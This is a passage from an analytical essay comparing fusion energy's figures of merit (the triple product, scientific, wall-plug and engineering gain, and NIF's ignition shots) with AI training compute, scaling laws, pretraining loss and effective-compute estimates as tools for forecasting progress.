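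Some of that slippage comes from comparing different milestones. A tokamak can run for years on ordinary hydrogen before operators add tritium, and only the tritium stage would show its full performance. But the physics target hardly moved while the dates slipped. *ITER for DESY* (Lister, 2007) gives a temperature and a density times confinement time that multiply to 6.1 × 10²¹, and Wurzel and Hsu's figure is 7.4 × 10²¹.

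SPARC should get there first. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for Commonwealth Fusion Systems in August, Shankland (2026) says the company plans to start operating the machine "in coming months", begin with low-performance plasmas and work up to a gain above 1. The company designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so it has some margin. Wurzel and Hsu list the machine's projected triple product under 2027.

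Other companies have much less evidence for their dates. TAE Technologies thinks a commercial reactor is possible in the 2030s, according to The Spectator's *Are we finally about to crack fusion energy?*. Its best published triple product is about 2,000 times below breakeven for deuterium-tritium fuel, and the proton-boron fuel it has been testing is harder to burn. In a 2022 industry survey cited by Takeda and colleagues, three companies in four expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) puts pure fusion, at least by ITER's route, in the 22nd century at best. All of these forecasters had access to the same triple-product record, but it did little to narrow the range of their dates.

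### Extrapolating the record to ignition

A forecaster could have ignored all the plans and extended the triple-product curve, multiplying the average doubling time since T-3 in 1969 by the number of doublings still needed to reach 2.9 × 10²¹. Using Wurzel and Hsu's values, this method would have given the following forecasts at three dates.

| Latest record | Doubling time since 1969 | Times short of ignition | Predicted ignition |
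|---|---|---|---|
| Alcator A, 1978 | 11 months | 120 | 1984 |
| Alcator C, 1984 | 14 months | 24 | 1989 |
| TFTR, 1995 | 20 months | 3.7 | 1998 |

All three dates passed without ignition in a magnetic machine. A least-squares line through the nine successive tokamak records from 1969 to 1995 does no better. It gives almost the same doubling time, 1.7 years, but crosses the ignition requirement at about the time of TFTR's record shot, which fell short of it by a factor of nearly four.

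A more careful forecaster in 1995 would have noticed that growth was slowing and used only the years since 1984, over which the doubling time was about four years. That rate puts ignition in 2002 and the power-plant requirement of 5 × 10²¹ in about 2006. Even these dates were far too early, because TFTR still holds the tokamak record. If SPARC reaches its projected value in 2027, the average doubling time since 1995 will have been about 11 years.

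The exercise is also generous, since TFTR's plasma was far too hot for the lowest ignition requirement to apply. But the main error was in the assumed rate of progress. In 1995 physicists knew the threshold and that they needed fewer than two more doublings to reach it, but the record triple product then stopped rising for thirty years.

The same calculation for TAE today has its machines passing deuterium-tritium breakeven around 2029, if their triple product grows as fast as it did from 2017 to 2021. The triple product of tokamaks was growing almost as fast in 1978.

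### The comparison with Moore's law

Fusion researchers often say that the triple product grew faster than Moore's law, which describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In Physics World in 2004, Gia Tuong Hoang and Jean Jacquinot wrote that fusion performance had doubled every 1.8 years, compared with every two years for transistors and every three for the energy of particle accelerators. They counted from the first tokamaks of the late 1960s and put the total rise at almost 10,000-fold. A rise that large takes about 24 years at that rate, so the claim describes a period that ended in the 1990s.

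The fusion triple product grew only slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, fitted exponentials to several technologies. His results convert to doubling times of about 1.7 years for the triple product between 1969 and 1999 and 1.9 years for transistors between 1971 and 2009, a difference of only about one and a half times the combined statistical error. He also found that the speed of the fastest computers doubled every 1.1 years, faster than the triple product.

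The result also depends on the endpoints. ITER's *On the road to Geneva ... once more* compares the earliest machines, at about 5 × 10¹⁴, with a modern level of just over 10²⁰ and gets a tenfold rise per decade. That is a doubling every three years, slower than Moore's law. If transistor counts grew at Shiltsev's rate from 1995 to 2009, when his series ends, they rose about 180-fold, while the tokamak record did not rise.

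IFP objects to comparing fusion with Moore's law at all. Chips were already useful in 1971, so every doubling improved a working product, whereas doubling the performance of a fusion machine that barely works still leaves one that barely works. Early technologies also often improve far faster than Moore's law. Edison's light bulbs went from lasting 14.5 hours to nearly 1,400 in about a year, and fission reactors went from half a watt in 1942 to 10 million watts in 1954. Fusion's 40,000-fold rise over 26 years looks slow beside that. IFP acknowledges that Edison and Marconi drew on decades of earlier science, while fusion researchers had to work out plasma physics as they went. IFP's objection seems right, and it means that a forecaster can learn little from a growth rate without knowing how much improvement is still needed.

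### Why the curve flattened

Shiltsev attributes such exponential growth to engineers setting each new goal as a percentage or a multiple of what they have already achieved, so that a steady run of upgrades compounds. The growth lasts until they run out of ideas or money. At the Tevatron, an American particle collider, the rate of collisions first grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.7 years, then every 2 years, and after 2007 every 8.6 years.

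The big upgrades in tokamaks were new machines. IFP gives a rough rule that doubling a tokamak's radius might quadruple its confinement time, so the obvious next step was to build bigger. A bigger machine required an appropriation and then many years of work. US spending on fusion rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, and TFTR was under construction by 1976. It produced its first plasma in 1982 and set its record, the last point on the curve, in 1995, about twenty years after the decision to build it.

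Someone who tracked construction starts instead of the triple product could therefore have seen the plateau coming, as Baldwin and colleagues did in 1990. Results were still improving, but they wrote that the progress of the 1980s had come from machines begun before the budget cuts and that the lack of new ones was already hampering further progress. The United States cancelled TFTR's planned successor that year, a cheaper substitute in 1991 and an even smaller one in 1996. According to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), the next step up in size had become too expensive for a single nation.

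Money does not fully explain the pace of fusion progress. Some of the gains were luck. West German researchers found a better-confined state of the plasma by accident in 1982, and the TFTR team doubled its confinement time in 1986 after an unusually thorough cleaning of the vessel. ITER has had the money to build since 2006 and is still decades late, which a physicist writing in Inference blames on its size and complex organisation. SPARC will test whether the next step has to be so large, because its builders rely on stronger superconducting magnets to get a similar triple product from a much smaller machine.

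### What the record did for the forecasts

The triple product's strength is that it correctly measured how far a machine was from ignition. When the British team announced fusion in ZETA, anyone with Lawson's formula and an accurate temperature could have calculated that gap. The same calculation applies to new fusion concepts today. The requirement has not changed since the 1950s, and the factor of nine between TFTR's record and ITER's target is still a fair measure of how much plasma performance must improve.

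The triple product did not help people forecast dates, and the way people presented it probably made such forecasts worse. Lister's 2007 slides plot it beside Moore's law, label it as doubling every 1.8 years, and mark ITER's target on the same chart. The tokamak record was then 12 years old. A viewer could easily have read off a date that no construction schedule supported.

It is harder to establish how often anyone based a forecast on the triple-product curve. ERDA's planners and Baldwin and colleagues worked from lists of machines, building times and budgets instead, so the trend was not responsible for their dates or their caution. ERDA's plan has held up well because it included the cost of meeting each date. US funding has since fallen below even the level of Logic I, the one schedule with no date for a power plant.

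## What fusion's measures leave out between breakeven and a power plant

No tokamak has reached ignition, but NIF, the laser facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, met the Lawson criteria for ignition in August 2021 and passed breakeven sixteen months later. Even its best shot since then released only a few per cent of the electrical energy the laser used. Building a power plant would also require solving problems that no measure of energy gain covers.

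### From first ignition to a gain of 4

Physicists could use Lawson's formula to work out what plasma they needed, but not how large a machine would produce it. John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed laser fusion in the 1960s, predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. It took 2 million, according to Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The National Ignition Facility began operating in 2009, and in 2015 government reviewers could not tell whether it would ever ignite its fuel (Thomas, 2022, *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*).

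NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal can, about a centimetre tall, that holds the fuel capsule. On 8 August 2021, shot N210808 released 1.3 million joules (MJ) of fusion energy from 1.89 MJ of laser light, a gain of about 0.7. Six months earlier, a shot with slightly more laser energy had released only 0.17 MJ. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) attributes the jump mainly to smoother capsules, a thinner tube for filling them, and smaller openings for the laser beams, which let fewer X-rays escape from the can.

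The shot met one definition of ignition but not another. It met the Lawson criteria because the helium nuclei heated the centre of the fuel faster than the centre lost energy, and the burn began to spread. But a 1997 review by the US National Academies had defined ignition as releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivers. Shot N221204 met that definition on 5 December 2022, releasing 3.1 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5. The team had raised the laser energy by 8% and made the capsule wall 7% thicker, and the fusion energy rose 2.4-fold.

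Small flaws have equally large effects this close to the threshold. In a series of five shots similar to N210808, uneven compression and stray capsule material in the fuel cut performance by a factor of roughly 2 to 5. Two repeats of N221204 had gains of 1.9 and 1.

The record shot, on 7 April 2025, released 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The same target design had released 5 MJ that February, and the laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Later shots have also ignited without beating the record. One on 22 June 2025 released 2.4 MJ (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach*, 2025), and one on 1 October released 3.6 MJ. The record was still 8.6 MJ in March 2026 (Evangelista, *NIF and JLF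 User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*, 2026).

### Why the triple product stops working at ignition

For a laser shot, the triple product is half the fuel's pressure multiplied by its burn time. The table gives Wurzel and Hsu's values for three shots and a value for the December 2022 shot calculated from the pressure and burn time in Abu-Shawareb's paper.

| Shot | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain | Temperature (keV) | Burn time (trillionths of a second) | Triple product (keV s per m³) |
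|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 0.053 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 154 | 1.7 × 10²² |
| February 2021 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 5.7 | 137 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| August 2021 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 89 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 75 | 1.4 × 10²² |

The December 2022 shot released almost 60 times as much energy as the 2017 shot, with a lower triple product. Before ignition, physicists improve a shot by compressing the hot centre harder or holding it together for longer, and both raise the triple product. Once the fuel ignites, the burn spreads outward into the colder fuel around it, and the extra heat from a better burn shortens the confinement time by blowing the capsule apart sooner.

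The energy released then depends mostly on what fraction of the surrounding fuel burns before the capsule flies apart. The triple product doesn't include this fraction, which was 0.24% in February 2021, 1.8% in August 2021 and 4.3% in December 2022.

Wurzel and Hsu write that the triple product declines in the best shots. It fell by about 9% between August 2021 and December 2022, less than the measurement error, and Abu-Shawareb describes the product of pressure and burn time as nearly constant. The triple product either fell slightly or stayed level while the fusion energy more than doubled, so Wurzel and Hsu switch to gain for the later shots. They expect the triple product to remain useful beyond breakeven in magnetic machines, provided the temperature is in the right range.

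### Scientific, wall-plug and engineering gain

Gain is fusion energy divided by some input energy, so it depends on which input is counted. NIF produced 3.1 MJ of fusion energy in December 2022, which gives four very different gains depending on the input used.

| Energy counted as the input | Amount (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the fuel absorbed as it was compressed | 0.018 | 173 |
| X-rays the capsule absorbed | 0.26 | 12 |
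| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Electricity the laser facility drew | about 205 | 0.015 |

Fusion has several measures of gain, which differ in the losses they include. Years before ignition, NIF had raised its fuel gain to about 1, but its scientific gain, which is measured against the laser light, was only 0.015. Scientific gain is what Q usually means, and breakeven is the point where it reaches 1. It is the right gain for judging the physics because it includes every loss between the laser beam and the fuel. Wall-plug gain also includes the losses in making the beam.

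The electricity figure comes from Abu-Shawareb, whose paper says the facility typically uses 100 times the laser energy. Thomas gives about 300 MJ for each 2 MJ shot, or 150 times. NIF is still more efficient than earlier fusion lasers, which turned about 0.2% of their electricity into light, according to a report from the National Academies Press. NIF's designers chose the laser and target for the best chance of ignition rather than for efficiency, and the facility's main purpose is to help the United States check ageing nuclear warheads without exploding them.

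The record shot of April 2025 used about 208 MJ of electricity to produce 2.08 MJ of laser light. That light set off fusion that released 8.6 MJ, for a scientific gain of 4.13 and a wall-plug gain of 0.04 (or 0.03 with Thomas's figure).

Fusion energy leaves the target as heat and fast particles, and a power plant would have to turn that energy into electricity. If NIF had used a turbine that converted a third of the heat, the 8.6 MJ of fusion energy and 2.08 MJ of absorbed light would have yielded about 3.6 MJ of electricity, less than 2% of what the laser drew.

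The engineering gain covers this whole loop. Wurzel and Hsu define it as the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it feeds back to run itself. Suppose the plant feeds back one unit, of which a fraction d reaches the target or plasma. Fusion adds Q times that amount, so the heat available is d × (Q + 1). If the turbine converts a fraction e of the heat into electricity, and the plant keeps one unit for the next round, then

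engineering gain = e × d × (Q + 1) − 1

At an engineering gain of zero, the plant generates just enough electricity to run itself and has none to sell. The formula gives −0.98 for the April 2025 shot. With NIF's laser and a turbine that converts a third of the heat to electricity, the engineering gain would reach zero only at a scientific gain of about 300.

Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical fusion energy will probably need a scientific gain of at least 20 in a magnetic machine and 100 in a laser machine. The formula shows why the two differ so much. If, for illustration, magnetic heating systems deliver half of their electricity to the plasma and a future laser delivers a tenth to the target, these scientific gains give almost the same engineering gain, about 2.5 for the magnetic machine and 2.4 for the laser machine. A laser developer can therefore make progress either by raising the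 scientific gain or by building a more efficient laser, but a chart of scientific gain would show only the first.

Livermore plans for a much lower gain at NIF in 2032 than extrapolating such a chart would suggest. NIF's record gain rose from 1.5 to 4.13 in 28 months, doubling about every 19 months, and at that rate it would reach 100 in 2032. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes Livermore's plan for that year, an upgrade that would raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ and the fusion energy above 30 MJ, for a gain of about 12. Yields above 200 MJ appear in the plan only in the 2040s, at a successor whose laser energy is not yet specified.

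The amount of fuel also limits the gain. The December 2022 capsule held 220 millionths of a gram of deuterium and tritium. If all of it had fused, it would have released about 74 MJ, a gain of 36. NIF would still have drawn almost three times that much energy in electricity.

### What a one-gigawatt plant would need

To send one gigawatt (GW) to the grid, as a large nuclear reactor does, a fusion plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity needs about 3 GW of fusion power, and more to run its own equipment. A measured gain, however high, does not show whether the plant could do the following:

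**A laser fusion plant must fire far more often than NIF does.** *×50 энергии, 10 выстрелов в секунду, 1000 модулей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Inertia Enterprises plans a laser that fires ten times a second for a plant of more than 1 GW. At that rate, each shot in the example plant must release about 300 MJ, 35 times NIF's record. The plant would have to pass breakeven ten times every second, while NIF did so at least ten times in total between December 2022 and October 2025. In 2022, Budil listed achieving more than one such shot a day as an unsolved problem.

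The plant would also use up 864,000 targets a day. Each shot would send about 28 kilowatt-hours to the grid, worth $1.40 at five cents per kilowatt-hour, and that would have to cover the target and all the plant's other costs. At NIF, by contrast, technicians scan the entire surface of each capsule under a microscope. They counted 70 pits on the December 2022 capsule and 269 on the one from August 2021. The plant's income would also depend on its average shot, whereas a record shows only the best one.

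A power plant would have to make its own tritium, because tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and almost none exists in nature. At 17.6 MeV per reaction, a plant producing 3 GW of fusion power continuously would burn about 170 kg of tritium a year. NIF's record shot burned about 15 millionths of a gram. The plant would breed tritium by surrounding the fuel with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape or end up in the structure, so the designers have to multiply the neutrons.

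Most of the fuel also passes through unburned. If the plant burned only 4.3% of its fuel, as the December 2022 experiment did, it would have to load about 23 times as much tritium as it consumed, then recover the rest and make new targets from it. A higher-gain target would burn a larger share, leaving less to recover. But even an ignited plasma, whose gain is infinite, would go out if the tritium ran short.

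**The plant must withstand its own neutrons.** Neutrons carry four fifths of the fusion power, or 2.4 GW in this plant, into the surrounding structure, displacing atoms in the metal and making some of it radioactive. Every second, the plant would release as many neutrons as almost 1,000 shots like NIF's in December 2022. NIF ignites its fuel only a few times a year, yet Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already has to harden some of its equipment against radiation from the highest-yield shots.

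**The plant must get rid of the heat.** The other fifth of the energy, 600 million watts (MW), stays in the plasma with the helium nuclei and eventually reaches the surfaces facing the plasma. In a magnetic machine with a gain of 20, external heating adds another 150 MW, for a total of 750 MW. JET's best pulse in 1997 had about 29 MW of heating from both sources, and only briefly. A higher gain helps very little, because the 600 MW from the helium nuclei would remain even at ignition, when there is no external heating.

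A power plant has to keep running, but the gain measured in one shot is the same even if the machine then stands idle for a month. A plant that runs half the time instead of all the time has double the construction cost per unit of electricity. NIF offers some evidence about wear, though it is a research laser with components about 20 years old. Debris has damaged its final optics, and Livermore has temporarily lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ, less than the record shot used.

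Crews are refurbishing the one-ton modules that hold those optics, starting with the 32 worst of the 192. Brunton, who directs NIF, reported in February 2026 that every module exchange so far had needed engineers outside normal hours. He expected the full refurbishment to last until fiscal year 2031 if the money arrived, and blamed earlier funding delays for letting the damage happen. A power plant's builders would presumably plan for maintenance from the start, but they would have to plan for more than 300 million shots a year.

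A power plant must be affordable. According to Thomas, the US Department of Energy expected NIF to cost about $1 billion when it first requested funding in the mid-1990s, and the figure rose to around $3.5 billion. But NIF is an experiment, and neither its cost nor ITER's much larger one is much of a guide to the price of a commercial plant. Physicists have tried to include cost in a figure of merit. Wurzel and Hsu mention the Sheffield parameter, which adjusts the triple product for how much plasma pressure a given magnetic field can hold, since strong magnets are expensive and hard to build. The parameter covers only one of a plant's many costs.

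### Whether the measures misled anyone

The physicists who use these measures have stated their limits clearly. Besides the warning in its abstract, Wurzel and Hsu's 2022 paper has a figure that shows energy gain as one of three equally important axes, alongside economics and social acceptance. They name materials, the fuel cycle, maintenance and regulation among the things that gain leaves out. Abu-Shawareb's paper on the breakeven shot says that a gain above 1 does not mean net energy in any practical sense, and lists the laser's energy use, shot rate, target robustness and cost as remaining work. According to Thomas, the speakers who announced the result in December 2022 were just as careful.

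Fusion companies also seem to have understood that the triple product does not rank future power plants. Wurzel and Hsu observe that most of them have chosen designs with lower demonstrated temperatures, densities and confinement times than tokamaks or lasers, because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept. The companies may be wrong about the costs.

The vocabulary is harder to defend. Someone who hears that a machine has passed breakeven will assume that it produced as much electricity as it used, but NIF produced only heat, equal to 1.5% of the electricity it used. "Ignition" has two definitions, which NIF met sixteen months apart. A chart whose highest line is ignition also gives the impression that a machine at that line is finished, because the chart doesn't show the remaining problems.

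These problems also received much less money. Thomas reports that the US nuclear weapons agency was spending $580 million a year on laser fusion and related work in 2022, while the Department of Energy had requested $3 million for turning such fusion into an energy source. This imbalance follows from NIF's weapons mission more than from any figure of merit. Wurzel and Hsu write that plasma physics has dominated fusion research as a whole since the 1950s. It made sense to work on the plasma first, because a tritium breeding system is useless without a plasma that burns.

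Most of the blame for overoptimistic readings therefore belongs to people who left out the stated limits. But even a careful reader could not have used the triple product or the gain to date a power plant, because the remaining work is measured in different units: shots per second, kilograms of tritium, years between repairs, and dollars. When Budil announced the breakeven result, eight days after the shot that physicists had worked toward for sixty years, she estimated that a few decades of concerted research might put Livermore in a position to build a plant. Her estimate was an expert's judgement about lasers, targets and investment.

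## Training compute as a physical measure of AI progress

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a physical quantity like density or temperature. It is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Each operation adds or multiplies two numbers and counts as one FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The count is on a ratio scale, since zero operations means no training at all. (Chip makers have moved to less precise numbers over the years, so a FLOP is now slightly less work than it was.)

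Compute also has a counterpart to Lawson's calculation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate from biology how much compute it would take to train transformative AI.

### Counting the operations

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely next time. The prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because each parameter multiplies a number and the product goes into a running sum. Working out the adjustments takes about 4 more. For N parameters and D tokens of text, the total is

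C = 6ND

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

An outsider who doesn't know N and D can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

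*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The triple product of tokamaks doubled every 11 months in its best decade, so compute has grown about twice as fast.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. The power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though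 that includes the cost of serving customers.

Some of these sources of growth will run out. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than nine months make little economic sense. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading developers have outpaced that growth by taking a larger share of the chips, and Epoch AI notes that their growth will depend more directly on total production once that share is large. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes 4.3 years at the present rate but would take 7.5 years at the growth rate of chip sales.

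Forecasters can at least see what construction is planned for the next few years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, whereas TFTR set its record about twenty years after the decision to build it. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one with the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028.

### What compute buys

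Pretraining directly lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If a model assigns the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

Loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, and this scaling law is the most lawlike relation in the field. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

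loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. For GPT-3 they were about 0.06 and 0.25, which brought the total loss to 2.00. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take a hundred times the compute and reach a loss of about 1.85.

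The curve holds over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a company building coding agents, reports the loss on unseen research papers for four models trained with 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, each using about ten times the compute of the one before. The loss fell from 0.527 to 0.463, 0.407 and then 0.383 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models with different tokens. Developers use such curves to predict how well a large model will perform before paying to train it.

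But researchers fitted the exponents to data, whereas Lawson derived his criteria from a power balance. The formula also predicts only a model's loss, which is a measure of its prediction error. It does not give the loss at which a model can prove a theorem or run a business, so a forecaster has to find that out by observing what models at each loss can do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took this approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed in November that developers publish their pretraining losses as a shared measure of progress, and he released OpenAI's own. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

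This threshold was stated in advance and in the same units as the measure, which is rare in AI. But it is one expert's extrapolation from what earlier models could do, and the date it implies depends heavily on which years set the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in about five months. At the slower rate, it would take almost three years.

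In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the blogger gw suggests that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly a one-time catch-up, and extending it would repeat the mistake of extending the tokamak curve from 1978. Another year of data should help distinguish a catch-up from a lasting faster trend.

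### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Since 2024, developers have improved models in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter at run time, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a 100,000-token attempt and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a 1,000-token one, although its training compute is the same in both cases.

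Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-authored the first scaling laws for language models, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives the figures he used. The right-hand column is Anthropic's in-house capability index, which is related to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

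| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in score. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Similarly, after ignition at NIF, the fusion energy more than doubled while the triple product stayed level or fell.

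It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning, because developers adopted both within the same few months. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster at about that time.

Kaplan has two other worries about using loss to set limits on AI development. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, and a cap on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make progress. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

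### Effective compute

Raw compute is also a weak measure because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, counting reinforcement learning. Many used far less, including some that were the most capable models of their day. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in December, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

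Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a sixth of the compute, 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method counts as 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one.

The difficulty is estimating the multiplier. Better algorithms and bigger training runs arrived together, so a forecaster has to separate their effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does it as follows:

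1. Assume that capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms.
2. Estimate k from families of models that share one training method and differ mainly in size. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families give an average of 0.168.
3. Use that k to calculate b for each frontier model, and see how fast b rises. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much each year.

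The estimated yearly gain from algorithmic progress depends heavily on k, which differs across the three model families. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a gain of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20 times. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50 times a year.

The method also assumes that an algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses evidence that many algorithms do not. In a hypothetical example, a new design reduces the compute needed by only about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of four at 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates of algorithmic progress then depend on the scale of the training runs used to measure it.

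Experiments at small scale find much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining the public training methods and the public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text contributed a factor of 12 over the period, and better methods a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is 44, or a factor of 1.9 a year. A factor of 6 a year would have compounded to about 47,000. A forecaster still has to choose a rate, even though the two results may both be right about what they measured, since the experiment left out reinforcement learning and whatever companies kept secret.

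The measured gain in compute efficiency also depends on the test. Magic matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less training compute, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. The factor was 48 on computer code, 45 on research papers and 127 on worked mathematics. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model, the factors on the same three tests were 47, 35 and 15.

Effective compute grows about 30-fold a year (5 × 6), but the uncertainty range is 5- to 250-fold. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the algorithmic factor, which is inferred statistically, whereas the FLOP factor is a count of physical operations with a modest error.

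### A requirement derived from the brain

People tried to derive a compute threshold long before anyone trained a large language model. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

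A computer as fast as the brain would still have to learn, as a brain does, so Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as "biological anchors", estimated the compute needed for training.

A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between its cells. Each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central estimate and assumed that an AI model would need ten times as much.

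She used several anchors to estimate the training requirement, because nobody knew which comparison was right. A person takes about a billion seconds to grow up and gain some experience, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in learning what an adult knows. At the other extreme, she counted the computation behind the brain's evolution. The nervous systems of all our ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years.

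Estimates that rely on scaling laws fall between these. They are based on how many training examples a network that runs about as fast as a brain would need. The total then depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might get none for years. Cotra used short, medium and long versions of this estimate and gave them a combined weight of 65%. She gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% to the evolution anchor and 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome. The remaining 10% covered the chance that none of these would be enough.

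Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, and her median date was about 2050. She assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two or three years, and that spending on one training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and could eventually rise to 1% of a large country's output.

### Davidson's model and GATE

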